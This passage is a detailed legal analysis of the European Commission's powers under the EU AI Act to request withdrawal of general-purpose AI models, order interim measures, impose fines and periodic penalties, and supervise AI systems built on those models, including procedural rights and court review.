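The obvious danger is that the Commission will accept weak commitments. In competition cases, it must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and invite comments before it accepts them. The European Commission's text of Article 93 contains no such requirement, so rivals, customers and independent researchers may have no chance to point out, for example, that a promised filter is easy to bypass. It also has no rules on how long commitments last or who checks them. The Commission could and should specify both in its decision.

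### The provider's right to reply

The Commission must normally hear the provider before it requests a measure. Article 94, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, a general law on product checks. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company must have at least ten working days to comment beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent. Lawmakers wrote these rules for orders about products, whereas Article 93 lets the Commission request measures. But Article 94 would achieve very little if it did not cover those requests.

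In an ordinary case, a provider would have at least two weeks' warning of a withdrawal. The Commission can also order urgent interim measures under separate rules.

A provider that faces a fine has more detailed rights under the Procedural Regulation. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the case against it. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing and can ask for an extension before the deadline. The response may not exceed 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters on each. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. Fifty pages is short for a dispute about how to test a frontier model, so much of the technical argument will probably appear in expert reports attached as evidence.

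Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file, but may not show it to the provider. This confidentiality protects, for example, a rival developer that has given the Commission confidential test results. The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the Scientific Panel, so a provider may never learn how the panel debated an alert about its model.

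If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. If the proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must hear that company first. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its binding commitments, if the measures the Commission requested prove ineffective, if the Commission relied on wrong or incomplete information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A settlement therefore gives a provider only limited assurance that the case will stay closed, particularly if updates are still adding new abilities to the model.

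The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct in question or, if the conduct continues, from its end. Information requests, demands for access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart this period, normally up to a total of ten years.

These detailed rules apply to fines, and the Commission may request Article 93 measures before it opens any proceedings. A provider could have 21 days and access to the file before a fine of a few million euros, but only ten working days and no express right to the file before a request to withdraw a model that earns billions. Two protections soften this difference. A provider that refuses the request will get the fuller procedure before the Commission can fine it for refusing, and it can invoke the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to see their own file. But a provider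 that complies right away loses its EU sales of that model after a fairly limited procedure.

### Staff and political will

The rules set the Commission no deadline for finishing an investigation, so its pace will depend heavily on staff. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's members had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. By the end of July, a Commission official put the total at 145, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

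McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding another 38 people. According to Soares, however, the Commission had only proposed these posts, and they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The AI Office's safety and compliance teams together had 72 people in July, and the Office also has to supervise many AI systems. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

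A shortage of testers matters most for requests under limb (b), which require an evaluation first. It matters less if a provider's own documents prove a breach that limb (c) covers, because a few lawyers could prepare that case. The Commission would then mainly need the political will to take a popular American product away from European users.

The Commission faces considerable pressure not to use its new powers. Soares reports that after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". But researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission in an open letter to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

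Criticism continued after enforcement began. In early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described complaints within Europe about the pace and resourcing of the work, and reported that even an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had criticised the Commission. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were again asking EU leaders to back full enforcement.

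The Commission says it will use the powers if it has to. On 11 September, Regnier said that providers needed to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules despite American opposition to international regulation.

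Those statements make a recall conceivable, but the Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests it would act more slowly. That law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. Christoph recalls that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office has started at a similar pace. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic by October. In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and formal investigations were possible before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

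## Can the Commission block a model before it has established a breach?

On paper, the Commission can block a general-purpose model before it has finished establishing a breach. Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation lets it order urgent interim measures against the model's provider, including an order that keeps the model off the market. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). But the AI Act has no article on interim measures against models, and a provider that received such an order would probably argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators never granted.

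### What the Commission has to show

The European Commission's text sets three conditions:

- the matter is urgent because serious damage threatens health, "safety requirements" or some other public interest that the AI Act protects;
- the Commission has made a prima facie finding, meaning a finding at first sight, that the provider has infringed the Act;
- the Commission has not yet opened proceedings for a fine.

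The wording of the first condition is odd, because a requirement cannot be damaged. It seems to come from Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), which uses similar words to describe when an authority may act without first hearing a company. "Public interest" is broad. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the environment as well as health and safety, so the Commission could in principle act against a model that people were using to disrupt an election, even if the model is not classified as having systemic risk.

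Competition cases give some idea of what "prima facie" means. In 1990 the French television channel La Cinq asked the Commission for interim measures because the European Broadcasting Union kept refusing to admit it. The Commission declined, partly because a first look at the facts had not revealed a "clear and flagrant" breach. The Court of First Instance rejected that test in *La Cinq SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), because an interim measure does not require the same certainty as a final decision. If the same standard applies to AI, a safety report that omits a required test might be enough to show a prima facie breach, without the Commission having to evaluate the model first.

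However, danger without a breach is not enough to block a model. If a well-tested model turned out to help with a pathogen, as in the earlier example, the Commission would have to argue that the provider was now failing to mitigate a known risk. That would be even harder to argue for an older model whose provider has until August 2027 to comply.

Article 5(3) refers to any infringement of the AI Act, so it covers breaches of Article 55, which limb (a) of Article 93 does not. The Commission could therefore order a frontier model off the market because its provider had skipped adversarial testing.

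Article 5(3) gives blocking a model only as an example, so the Commission could also choose a milder measure, such as an order to add a filter or stop accepting new customers. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked for explicit confirmation that the power covers models already on sale. The Commission did not add that confirmation, but the power almost certainly covers such models because "making available" in the Act includes continuing supply.

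### No time limit and no express hearing

Three other EU laws give the Commission this kind of power in their main text: the competition rules (EUR-Lex, 2009), the Digital Services Act (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*) and the Digital Markets Act (Prighter), which regulates the largest digital "gatekeepers".

| Provision | When the Commission can act | Damage it must fear | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
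| Regulation 1/2003 (competition), Article 8 | No stage specified | Serious and irreparable damage to competition | Fixed period, renewable |
| Digital Services Act, Article 70 | During proceedings | Serious damage to users of the service | Fixed period, renewable |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 24 | During proceedings | Serious and irreparable damage to business users or end users | Fixed period, renewable |
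| Procedural Regulation, Article 5(3) | Before proceedings | Serious damage to health, safety or other public interests | Not specified |

Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for an order and has no rule on renewal, and the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to open proceedings after an order. Read literally, the regulation could allow an order to last indefinitely, and the provider might never see the Commission's file, because access begins only with the preliminary findings. A court would be unlikely to accept that, because an order with no foreseeable end is not really interim and would be hard to defend as proportionate.

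The two platform laws have the opposite timing. Uuk calls it "arbitrary" to limit the power to the period before proceedings, since investigations of complex models take a long time and a serious risk may emerge halfway through. If the Commission opened a case about a provider's cybersecurity and discovered two months later that someone was stealing the weights, it would have to make a request under Article 93, or argue that the new danger involved a separate breach for which it had not yet opened proceedings. It is also unclear whether an existing order remains in force once proceedings begin.

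The technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) complained that the draft gave providers no right to be heard before an interim order. Article 94 of the AI Act probably fills part of this gap, because it normally gives model providers ten working days to comment. But the Commission can skip the comment period if the matter is too urgent, and interim measures are always urgent.

Even in urgent cases, the provider should keep some right to be heard. If the Commission can wait two days, it can give the provider two days to comment. If it must act first, Article 18 requires it to hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and review the order promptly.

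### Does the AI Act allow interim measures at all?

The Procedural Regulation is an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted to settle the practical details of a law made by the European Parliament and the Council. It is based on Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which calls for detailed arrangements for evaluating models, and Article 101(6), which calls for detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards in proceedings that may lead to a fine. CCIA Europe argued that interim measures go beyond both the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation, which provide for them only against AI systems, and that the Commission should delete Article 5(3).

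The wording strongly supports this objection. An order to take a model off the market is not an arrangement for evaluating it. It does not fit easily into proceedings for a fine either, because the Commission can make the order only before those proceedings open. It is hardly a safeguard for the provider that receives it. Neither Article 1 of the European Commission's regulation, which sets out its subject matter, nor the preamble mentions interim measures. Recital 2 refers only to the possibility of "requesting" measures before proceedings open, which describes Article 93.

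The legislators also knew how to grant such a power, since they had done so in the main text of both platform laws in 2022, two years before they adopted the AI Act.

The Commission's best precedent for acting before it has established a breach is the Camera Care case. Camera Care, a Belfast photographic equipment business, complained in June 1979 that the manufacturer Hasselblad had cut off its supplies. It asked the Commission to make Hasselblad resume them during the investigation. Commission officials replied that Community law gave them no legal basis to do this. Camera Care went to court, and by the hearing the Commission had decided that it did have an implied power. Hasselblad argued that the Commission needed an express one.

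In *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could order interim measures under Regulation 17, the competition law of 1962, although the regulation did not mention them. Regulation 17 let the Commission order companies to end an infringement. The Court reasoned that the Commission could use this power in stages, starting with temporary protection if its final decision might otherwise come too late to be of any use.

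They required an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to the complainant, or of a situation "intolerable for the public interest". The measure had to be temporary, preserve the existing position and go no further than necessary. The company kept its essential procedural rights and could challenge the decision in court. If Article 5(3) depends on this precedent, the same conditions should apply to it. They would limit how long a measure could last and provide at least some of the missing right to a hearing.

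When a British MP raised the case two months later, the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, replied that there was "no question" of the Commission extending its powers, because the Court had ruled that the existing regulation already included the power to order interim measures (Hansard, 1980). The Commission could defend Article 5(3) in the same way, by arguing that the AI Act already contains this power by implication and that the Procedural Regulation merely sets out how to use it. An express provision is not essential, since EU competition law had no specific legislation on interim measures until Regulation 1/2003, according to the EU's submission to the OECD.

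Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" measures, which weakens the comparison with *Camera Care*. In that case, the Court derived the interim power from the Commission's right to take binding decisions, which it distinguished from the right to send companies recommendations. If a request is more like a recommendation, the Commission has no power to give a final order, and so no basis for a temporary one. But the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, so a request is in substance much closer to an order.

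The interim measures in *Camera Care* also had to be indispensable. Whether they would be under the AI Act depends on how a court reads limb (c) of Article 93. If limb (c) is a free-standing power, the Commission can request an immediate withdrawal in an emergency and hardly needs interim measures. If it is a last resort, the Commission needs them more, but a provider could object that Article 5(3) lets it avoid conditions the legislators set.

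The Commission's argument is strongest on the intermediate reading, which ties limb (c) to a breach of Chapter V or to a systemic risk identified in an evaluation. An interim order would then protect the public while the Commission finished proving the breach, much as the Court allowed in 1980.

Even so, Article 5(3) looks vulnerable to legal challenge. A court could uphold it as a temporary form of the power in Article 93, subject to the *Camera Care* conditions. It would be much harder to uphold as a separate power based only on Articles 92(6) and 101(6). The Commission could reduce the risk by making a request under Article 93 in the same decision, if the facts allow one.

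### What if the provider ignores the order?

The Commission may have little power to penalise a provider that disobeys an interim measure. Article 101(1) of the AI Act lists the conduct for which the Commission can fine a model provider. Point (c) covers failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but the list does not include disobeying an interim measure under the Procedural Regulation. By contrast, competition law and the Digital Services Act both make disobeying an interim order a separate ground for a fine.

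The Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying infringement once that was proved, but a provider that expects to win the main case would have little reason to obey the interim order. The Commission might also argue that an interim order is a kind of Article 93 measure, but its own regulation deals with the two in separate paragraphs, and courts tend to interpret penalties strictly. This is another reason for the Commission to make an Article 93 request at the same time, because ignoring that request would clearly fall under point (c).

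Daily penalties would suit an urgent order better than a single fine that arrives much later. However, Uuk pointed out that Article 101 and the draft regulation mentioned periodic penalty payments without specifying their grounds, procedure or maximum amount. The final regulation does not specify these either.

### The draft and what has happened since

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land (2026). CCIA Europe and Uuk both noted that many products may depend on one model. CCIA Europe warned that blocking a model could disrupt all those products, and that an order might be technically unworkable for open-source models. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, strongly supported the power because a fault in the model can spread to the same products very quickly.

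Both effects are real, and which matters more depends on the case. CCIA Europe's point about open-source models is strongest once many people have downloaded the weights.

CCIA Europe wanted Article 5(3) deleted or, failing that, wanted the Commission to need evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Uuk wanted the power to continue after proceedings opened. The Commission made none of these changes, and the final text closely matches the draft wording in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Commission did raise the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, among other changes. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, did not comment on interim measures. It asked for oral hearings and an independent arbiter for procedural disputes, but the final regulation provides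 for neither.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 5(3), and no court challenge to the provision had become public. The two-month period for challenging the regulation directly has passed, but a provider that receives an order can challenge that order and argue in the same case that Article 5(3) is invalid. It can also ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime, as the Court of First Instance did with a competition decision in *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001).

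The Commission has rarely used its interim powers in competition cases, even though Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 gives it a clear legal basis. It first relied on Article 8 in 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying certain contract terms.

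## What happens if a provider refuses?

A provider that refuses an Article 93 measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the AI Act gives the Commission itself no way to take the model off the market, so a provider that would rather pay than comply could in practice keep supplying it. No provider appears to have tested this yet. In early December 2026, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic.

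### Does a request bind the provider?

Under Article 75a, a newer article that covers AI systems, a company does not have to answer a "simple request" for information but must answer a formal decision (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under Article 75c, the AI Office can also "order" the company to comply with the Act.

Article 93 is worded more weakly. Under Article 93(1) the Commission "may request" a measure, while under Article 93(3) it can make a provider's commitments binding "by decision". A provider could argue that the legislators would have used similar wording in Article 93(1) if they had meant requests to be binding.

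The penalties suggest that a request under Article 93 is binding. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* lists that failure as an infringement of the provider's obligations. The same part of the Act also uses "request" for compulsory steps. For example, the Commission can "request" access to a model, and under the Procedural Regulation it does so in a decision with a time limit. Christoph describes Article 93 as a power to "require" measures.

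A request is binding in substance because the provider has no right to ignore it, but it still needs a definite form. An information request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, while Article 93 sets no such requirements. A provider could hardly be said to "fail to comply" with an AI Office email that named no measure or deadline. The Commission would be wise to adopt a formal decision that identifies the model, the measure and the deadline.

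Whether a request is binding also affects when the provider can go to court. A company has two months to challenge a Commission act that has binding legal effects on it. The provider can therefore challenge a binding request immediately, but to contest a non-binding one it has to refuse, wait for a fine and argue then. Under Recital 169, the EU courts can review all the Commission's "decisions" under the Act, but it is unclear whether every request counts as a decision. A cautious provider would sue within the two months anyway, because a binding decision becomes final if it isn't challenged in time, and the court might then refuse to hear the same objections in a case about the fine.

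### The fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, and notes that the percentage is lower than under the Digital Services Act (6%) or the EU's data protection law (4%).

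Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its corporate group. If the provider is a subsidiary, the parties will probably dispute whether the parent's revenue counts.

A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times its annual revenue. The Act's rules on AI systems cap smaller companies' fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101 has no equivalent, so a small model developer would have to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

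A provider faces the same maximum fine whether it infringes the Act, mishandles an information request, refuses to comply with a measure, or denies access for an evaluation. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for failures involving information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million.

A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A company that refuses a clear request acts intentionally, even if it sincerely believes the request is unlawful. In competition cases, that kind of mistake rarely excuses a company. Its main defence is to have the request annulled. Fault is harder to show if the provider tries to comply and fails. A developer that removes its official download and asks other sites to do the same has probably not been negligent just because copies of the weights still circulate.

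When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. A week's delay in removing a model that lacked paperwork should lead to a much smaller fine than months of refusing to remove a dangerous one.

Breaking a binding commitment is not on the list of conduct for which providers of general-purpose AI models can be fined, although Article 75c expressly lists it for AI systems. The Commission could argue that a provider that breaks a commitment has infringed the Act in general. It could also reopen the case, request the same measure under Article 93 and fine the provider if it refuses. The second route is legally safer but gives the provider more time.

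### Daily payments

A periodic penalty payment grows each day until a company complies. Article 101 mentions these payments in its rules on setting the amount of a penalty, but its opening words authorise only fines, and its paragraph on court review covers only fines. The mention looks like a leftover from drafting. The Procedural Regulation also mentions these payments in its rules on limitation periods, but it is an implementing regulation, and the Commission cannot use one to create a penalty that the Act lacks.

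The legislators could have filled this gap in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus introduced daily penalty payments in Article 75c. But they limited those payments to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises and left Article 101 unchanged. Recital 33 (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*) also lists periodic penalties among the Office's powers over AI systems. A court would therefore have little reason to read such penalties into the rules for models.

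Article 75c caps the daily payment at 5% of a company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", measured over the previous financial year. The wording is unclear. If "average daily" applies to turnover as well as income, the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is

€20 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €2.74 million a day

| Days of refusal | Maximum total of daily payments |
|---|---|
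| 30 | €82 million |
| 90 | €247 million |
| 219 | €600 million |
| 365 | €1 billion |

The daily payments take 219 days to reach €600 million, the maximum fine for a model provider of the same size. The number of days is the same for any company with a turnover above €500 million, because the maximum fine and the daily payment are both proportional to turnover.

Read literally, the phrase could also set the cap at 5% of *annual* turnover for each day. In the example, that would be €1 billion a day, which would exceed the maximum fine in under 15 hours. The legislators are very unlikely to have intended that. The Digital Services Act contains the same awkward phrase, but the Digital Markets Act refers plainly to average daily worldwide turnover, which supports the smaller figure.

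Using the smaller figure, a single maximum fine is more than the total of the daily payments for the first seven months. Daily payments still put more pressure on a company that refuses to act, because the total grows each day until the company complies. The Commission can fine a model provider only after issuing preliminary findings and allowing at least 21 days for a reply. By then the provider may have little financial reason to comply, unless it expects the Commission to reduce the fine or start another case.

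If a company makes both a model and a chatbot built on it, the AI Office could use daily penalty payments to enforce an order against the chatbot, but could not use them to make the company stop selling the model to other firms.

### Going to court

The provider can challenge both the request and any later fine in court. Judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. Their power over a request is narrower. They can annul all or part of it if it is unlawful, but they could not replace it with a different measure, such as an order to add a filter instead of withdrawing the model.

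EU judges tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, although they check that its facts are accurate and its reasoning is coherent. A provider would therefore probably do better to raise legal objections than to dispute how the Commission interprets a biology benchmark. It could argue, for example, that Article 93(1)(c) requires a breach that the Commission has not shown, that a milder measure would have worked, or that the Commission did not hear its side.

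Challenging the request in court does not suspend it. The provider must apply separately for suspension, normally to the President of the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It must show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The President weighs that harm against the public interest, and can suspend the request while considering the application.

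Financial loss is not usually irreparable, because money can make up for it later, unless the loss threatens the company's survival. A model provider would have to show something more, and could argue that customers who rebuild their products on a rival's model will never come back. This argument might succeed if the Commission had asked for withdrawal over a missing copyright policy, but it would probably fail if the model was helping people make a pathogen, because the possible harm to the public would be far worse.

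Suspending a fine matters less in practice, because a company that appeals a fine in a competition case can usually give the Commission a bank guarantee instead of paying immediately. The same arrangement would suit AI cases.

A provider gains little by dragging out litigation. Under the European Commission's Procedural Regulation, the five-year limit for imposing a fine pauses while the decision is before the Court of Justice. For a continuing refusal, the limit does not start until the refusal ends. If a provider ignored a request in March 2027 and complied in March 2028, the Commission would have until March 2033 to fine it. Investigative steps that restart the period could extend that deadline to as late as March 2038, plus any time in court.

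CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) objected to these rules, asking that each interruption pause the period instead of restarting it and that the ten-year maximum be absolute. The Commission accepted neither change. A shorter limit would reward providers for delay, although ten years is a long time in an industry that replaces its models every few months.

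### Providers with no assets in the EU

The European Commission emphasises that the duties apply to providers wherever they are based, but collecting a fine depends on where their assets are. Within the EU, a Commission fine is directly enforceable under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. National authorities check only that the decision is authentic, then collect the fine under their own civil procedure. Depending on national law, they could seize bank accounts or payments that European customers owe the provider. Most large American developers have European subsidiaries and customers, so they would struggle to keep all their assets out of reach.

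A developer with no assets in the EU could ignore a fine. The EU Treaty rule that makes the Commission's fines enforceable does not bind courts outside the EU, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. The Commission could not itself seize assets in the United States or China.

The authorised representative makes it easier to contact a provider, but does less to help collect a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of Article 54, the AI Office can address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider", so the provider could hardly claim that it never received a request. But Article 101 allows fines only against providers, so the Commission cannot make the representative pay.

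If a provider openly refused to comply with a request, its representative would probably also have to end the mandate. The provider would then have no representative, which is a breach unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk. The Commission could request a new appointment under Article 93(1)(a), but the provider might well refuse that request too.

The Commission has five years from the day a fine becomes final to enforce payment. Each attempt by the Commission, or by a member state acting at its request, restarts the period, and the Procedural Regulation sets no overall maximum. A provider that later opens an office in Dublin could therefore still have to pay. This matters much less to a provider that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the EU than to one that hopes to do business there.

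### If the provider simply pays

A provider that pays the fine must still carry out the measure. The AI Act does not let the Commission carry it out instead, so the Commission cannot use Article 93 to switch off the provider's servers, delete its weights or block its website. Whether it could act through a hosting company depends on other rules.

For some companies, the fine alone may not be enough to make withdrawing a model cheaper than refusing. Suppose a provider has a turnover of €20 billion, earns a fifth of it in the EU, and gets half of that EU revenue from the model in question. Withdrawal would cost it €2 billion in revenue a year, while the maximum fine would be €600 million, or less than four months of that revenue. The actual comparison would depend on profit and on how many customers would move to another of the company's models.

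The Commission's best option is to fine the provider again. Article 101 does not expressly address repeated fines, and the provider would object that EU law does not allow a second punishment for the same conduct. That objection is weak if the second fine covers only the refusal after the first. The Commission could make its position clearer by issuing a new request with a new deadline. Each fine would still need its own preliminary findings and time for a reply, so this would be a slow substitute for daily payments. Even a maximum fine every year would leave the company in the example with €1.4 billion a year in EU revenue from the model.

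The largest providers are unlikely to defy the Commission openly. They need European customers, some of whom would hesitate to build on a model that the Commission had tried to remove, and they have many other products that the EU regulates. Events in the United States in 2026 also suggest that they usually comply even when they object. As Perez recounts, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, although it objected and the request rested only on voluntary agreements. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but withdrew both models.

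Those companies were dealing with their own government, which has far more leverage over them than the EU does. If the US government encouraged an American provider to resist, the Commission might have to either fine the provider repeatedly or negotiate a compromise. Perez proposes an emergency power to order AI stopped through the infrastructure it runs on. An authority could then act without the provider's cooperation, but only where it could reach the machines.

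## What can market surveillance authorities and the AI Office order against products built on a model?

An authority can order an AI system off the EU market while leaving the model it is built on for sale. The powers over systems are in some ways stronger than the Article 93 powers over models. The authority gives orders instead of making requests, and if a company ignores a national authority's order, the authority must itself restrict or ban the product. But these powers are much narrower, because an order against one chatbot or piece of banking software does not affect other products that use the same model.

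### Who supervises which product

The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had made both the system and the model it was built on. The Act did not expressly exclude national authorities from supervising such systems, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. The Digital Omnibus extended the Office's competence and made it exclusive. These changes have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

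The AI Office alone now supervises an AI system if the system's provider, or another company in the same undertaking (broadly, the same corporate group), developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise most other AI systems.

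| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A model developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A tutoring app that uses another company's model | National authority |
| An AI assistant inside a designated search engine, whoever made the model | AI Office |
| A medical device that runs on its maker's own model | National authority for medical devices |
| Software for running a power grid, even on its maker's own model | National authority |
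| A bank's credit-scoring tool | National financial supervisor |
| A research tool for judges, even on its maker's own model | National authority |

The medical, power-grid, banking and court examples reflect exceptions in Article 75, which also cover systems that police and border authorities provide. A specialist supervisor usually already exists in these areas. But the exceptions apply only to the rule on developers' own systems. Read literally, they do not cover AI inside a very large platform, so the AI Office would supervise a court-research tool that was part of one.

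The preamble to the Omnibus, in the Future of Life Institute's text, justifies the change on grounds of coherence. The Commission already supervised general-purpose models and the largest platforms, so it seemed wasteful for dozens of national authorities to examine chatbots that combine the two.

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers the companies that provide these systems, but usually not their customers. If a recruitment agency uses a developer's chatbot to rank job applicants, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the agency. The national authority could therefore stop the agency from using the chatbot, but could not order the developer to change it.

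### What an authority can order

The powers come from Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act and from the Market Surveillance Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Article 74 of the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems by treating them as products. Under its Article 16(3), an authority can require a company to

- bring the product into compliance or remove the risk;
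- keep it off the market;
- withdraw or recall it immediately and alert the public;
- destroy it or make it unusable;
- add warnings, alert the users at risk, or meet set conditions before supplying it.

The measures in the last line are available only if the product is dangerous in certain conditions or to certain users. For example, an age check fits a chatbot that is harmful mainly to children, but would not be enough for one that endangers everyone.

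The wording on destruction is "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". Article 93 has no similar wording. Making software inoperable will normally mean switching it off, and the word "otherwise" means that deletion is only one way to comply. If a bank runs a downloaded model on its own servers, an authority could perhaps order the bank to delete that copy, because the copy is part of the banking product.

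The AI Office is much less likely to be able to use this power to make a developer destroy the original weights behind its chatbot. The developer may supply the same model to thousands of other firms, and the Act has separate rules for models. A court would probably see such an order as a way around Article 93, and as disproportionate when the developer could disable the chatbot instead.

Under Article 14(4), authorities can also acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. For example, an official could open an ordinary user account and test a chatbot without its provider knowing. For high-risk systems, authorities can see the training and testing data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

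### Does the product have to break a rule?

Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A faulty tool in one hospital is enough, because the danger does not have to be systemic. If the authority finds a breach of the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system.

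The rules a product can breach depend on the type of product. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and documentation. Far fewer requirements apply to an ordinary chatbot. It must not fall under the prohibitions in Article 5, and it must meet the transparency rules in Article 50, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI.

Providers can classify some systems in sensitive areas as not high-risk. Article 80 lets an authority check that classification and require full compliance if it was wrong. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules can also be fined.

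The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities often cannot use their strong powers because the product breaches no duty that is in force.

An authority's powers over a chatbot that is dangerous but lawful are less clear. One example would be a chatbot that tells people it is an AI and breaks no prohibition, but encourages some vulnerable users to harm themselves. The Article 82 procedure for AI systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk covers only high-risk systems. The Market Surveillance Regulation is broader. Its Article 14(4)(g) lets an authority require a company "to eliminate the risk", and the AI Office has that power too.

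The provider would object that the Market Surveillance Regulation applies only where no more specific rule has the same objective, and that Article 82 is such a rule. The AI Office could answer that Article 82 adds a procedure for high-risk systems but does not exempt other systems from orders. Both arguments are plausible. The Office would have a stronger case if it could also point to a breach, or if the Commission could act under the Digital Services Act.

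### How the AI Office runs a product case

Articles 75a to 75d, which the Omnibus added, set out the AI Office's procedure. The Office can start gathering evidence on its own initiative or after a complaint from any person or company. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation by decision and must tell the company. It can inspect premises and order the company to give access to the system, explain how the system works, and keep relevant data. If the company has broken the rules, the Office can charge it the full cost of the case, including staff costs.

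Before it formally finds a breach, the AI Office must send the company preliminary findings that explain the measures it is considering. The company has the usual minimum of ten working days to comment, and can see the file on terms it negotiates with the Office or, if they cannot agree, on terms the Office sets. The Office then adopts a decision that establishes the breach and, where relevant, orders the company to remedy it by a deadline. The company must report what it has done.

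The company can try to settle by offering commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. Unlike commitments in a model case, these can cover any breach, including a missing transparency notice. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the facts change materially. The Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the parties' names and any penalties. Article 93, which governs model cases, contains no such duty, so the public may learn more about a case against a chatbot than about one against the model behind it.

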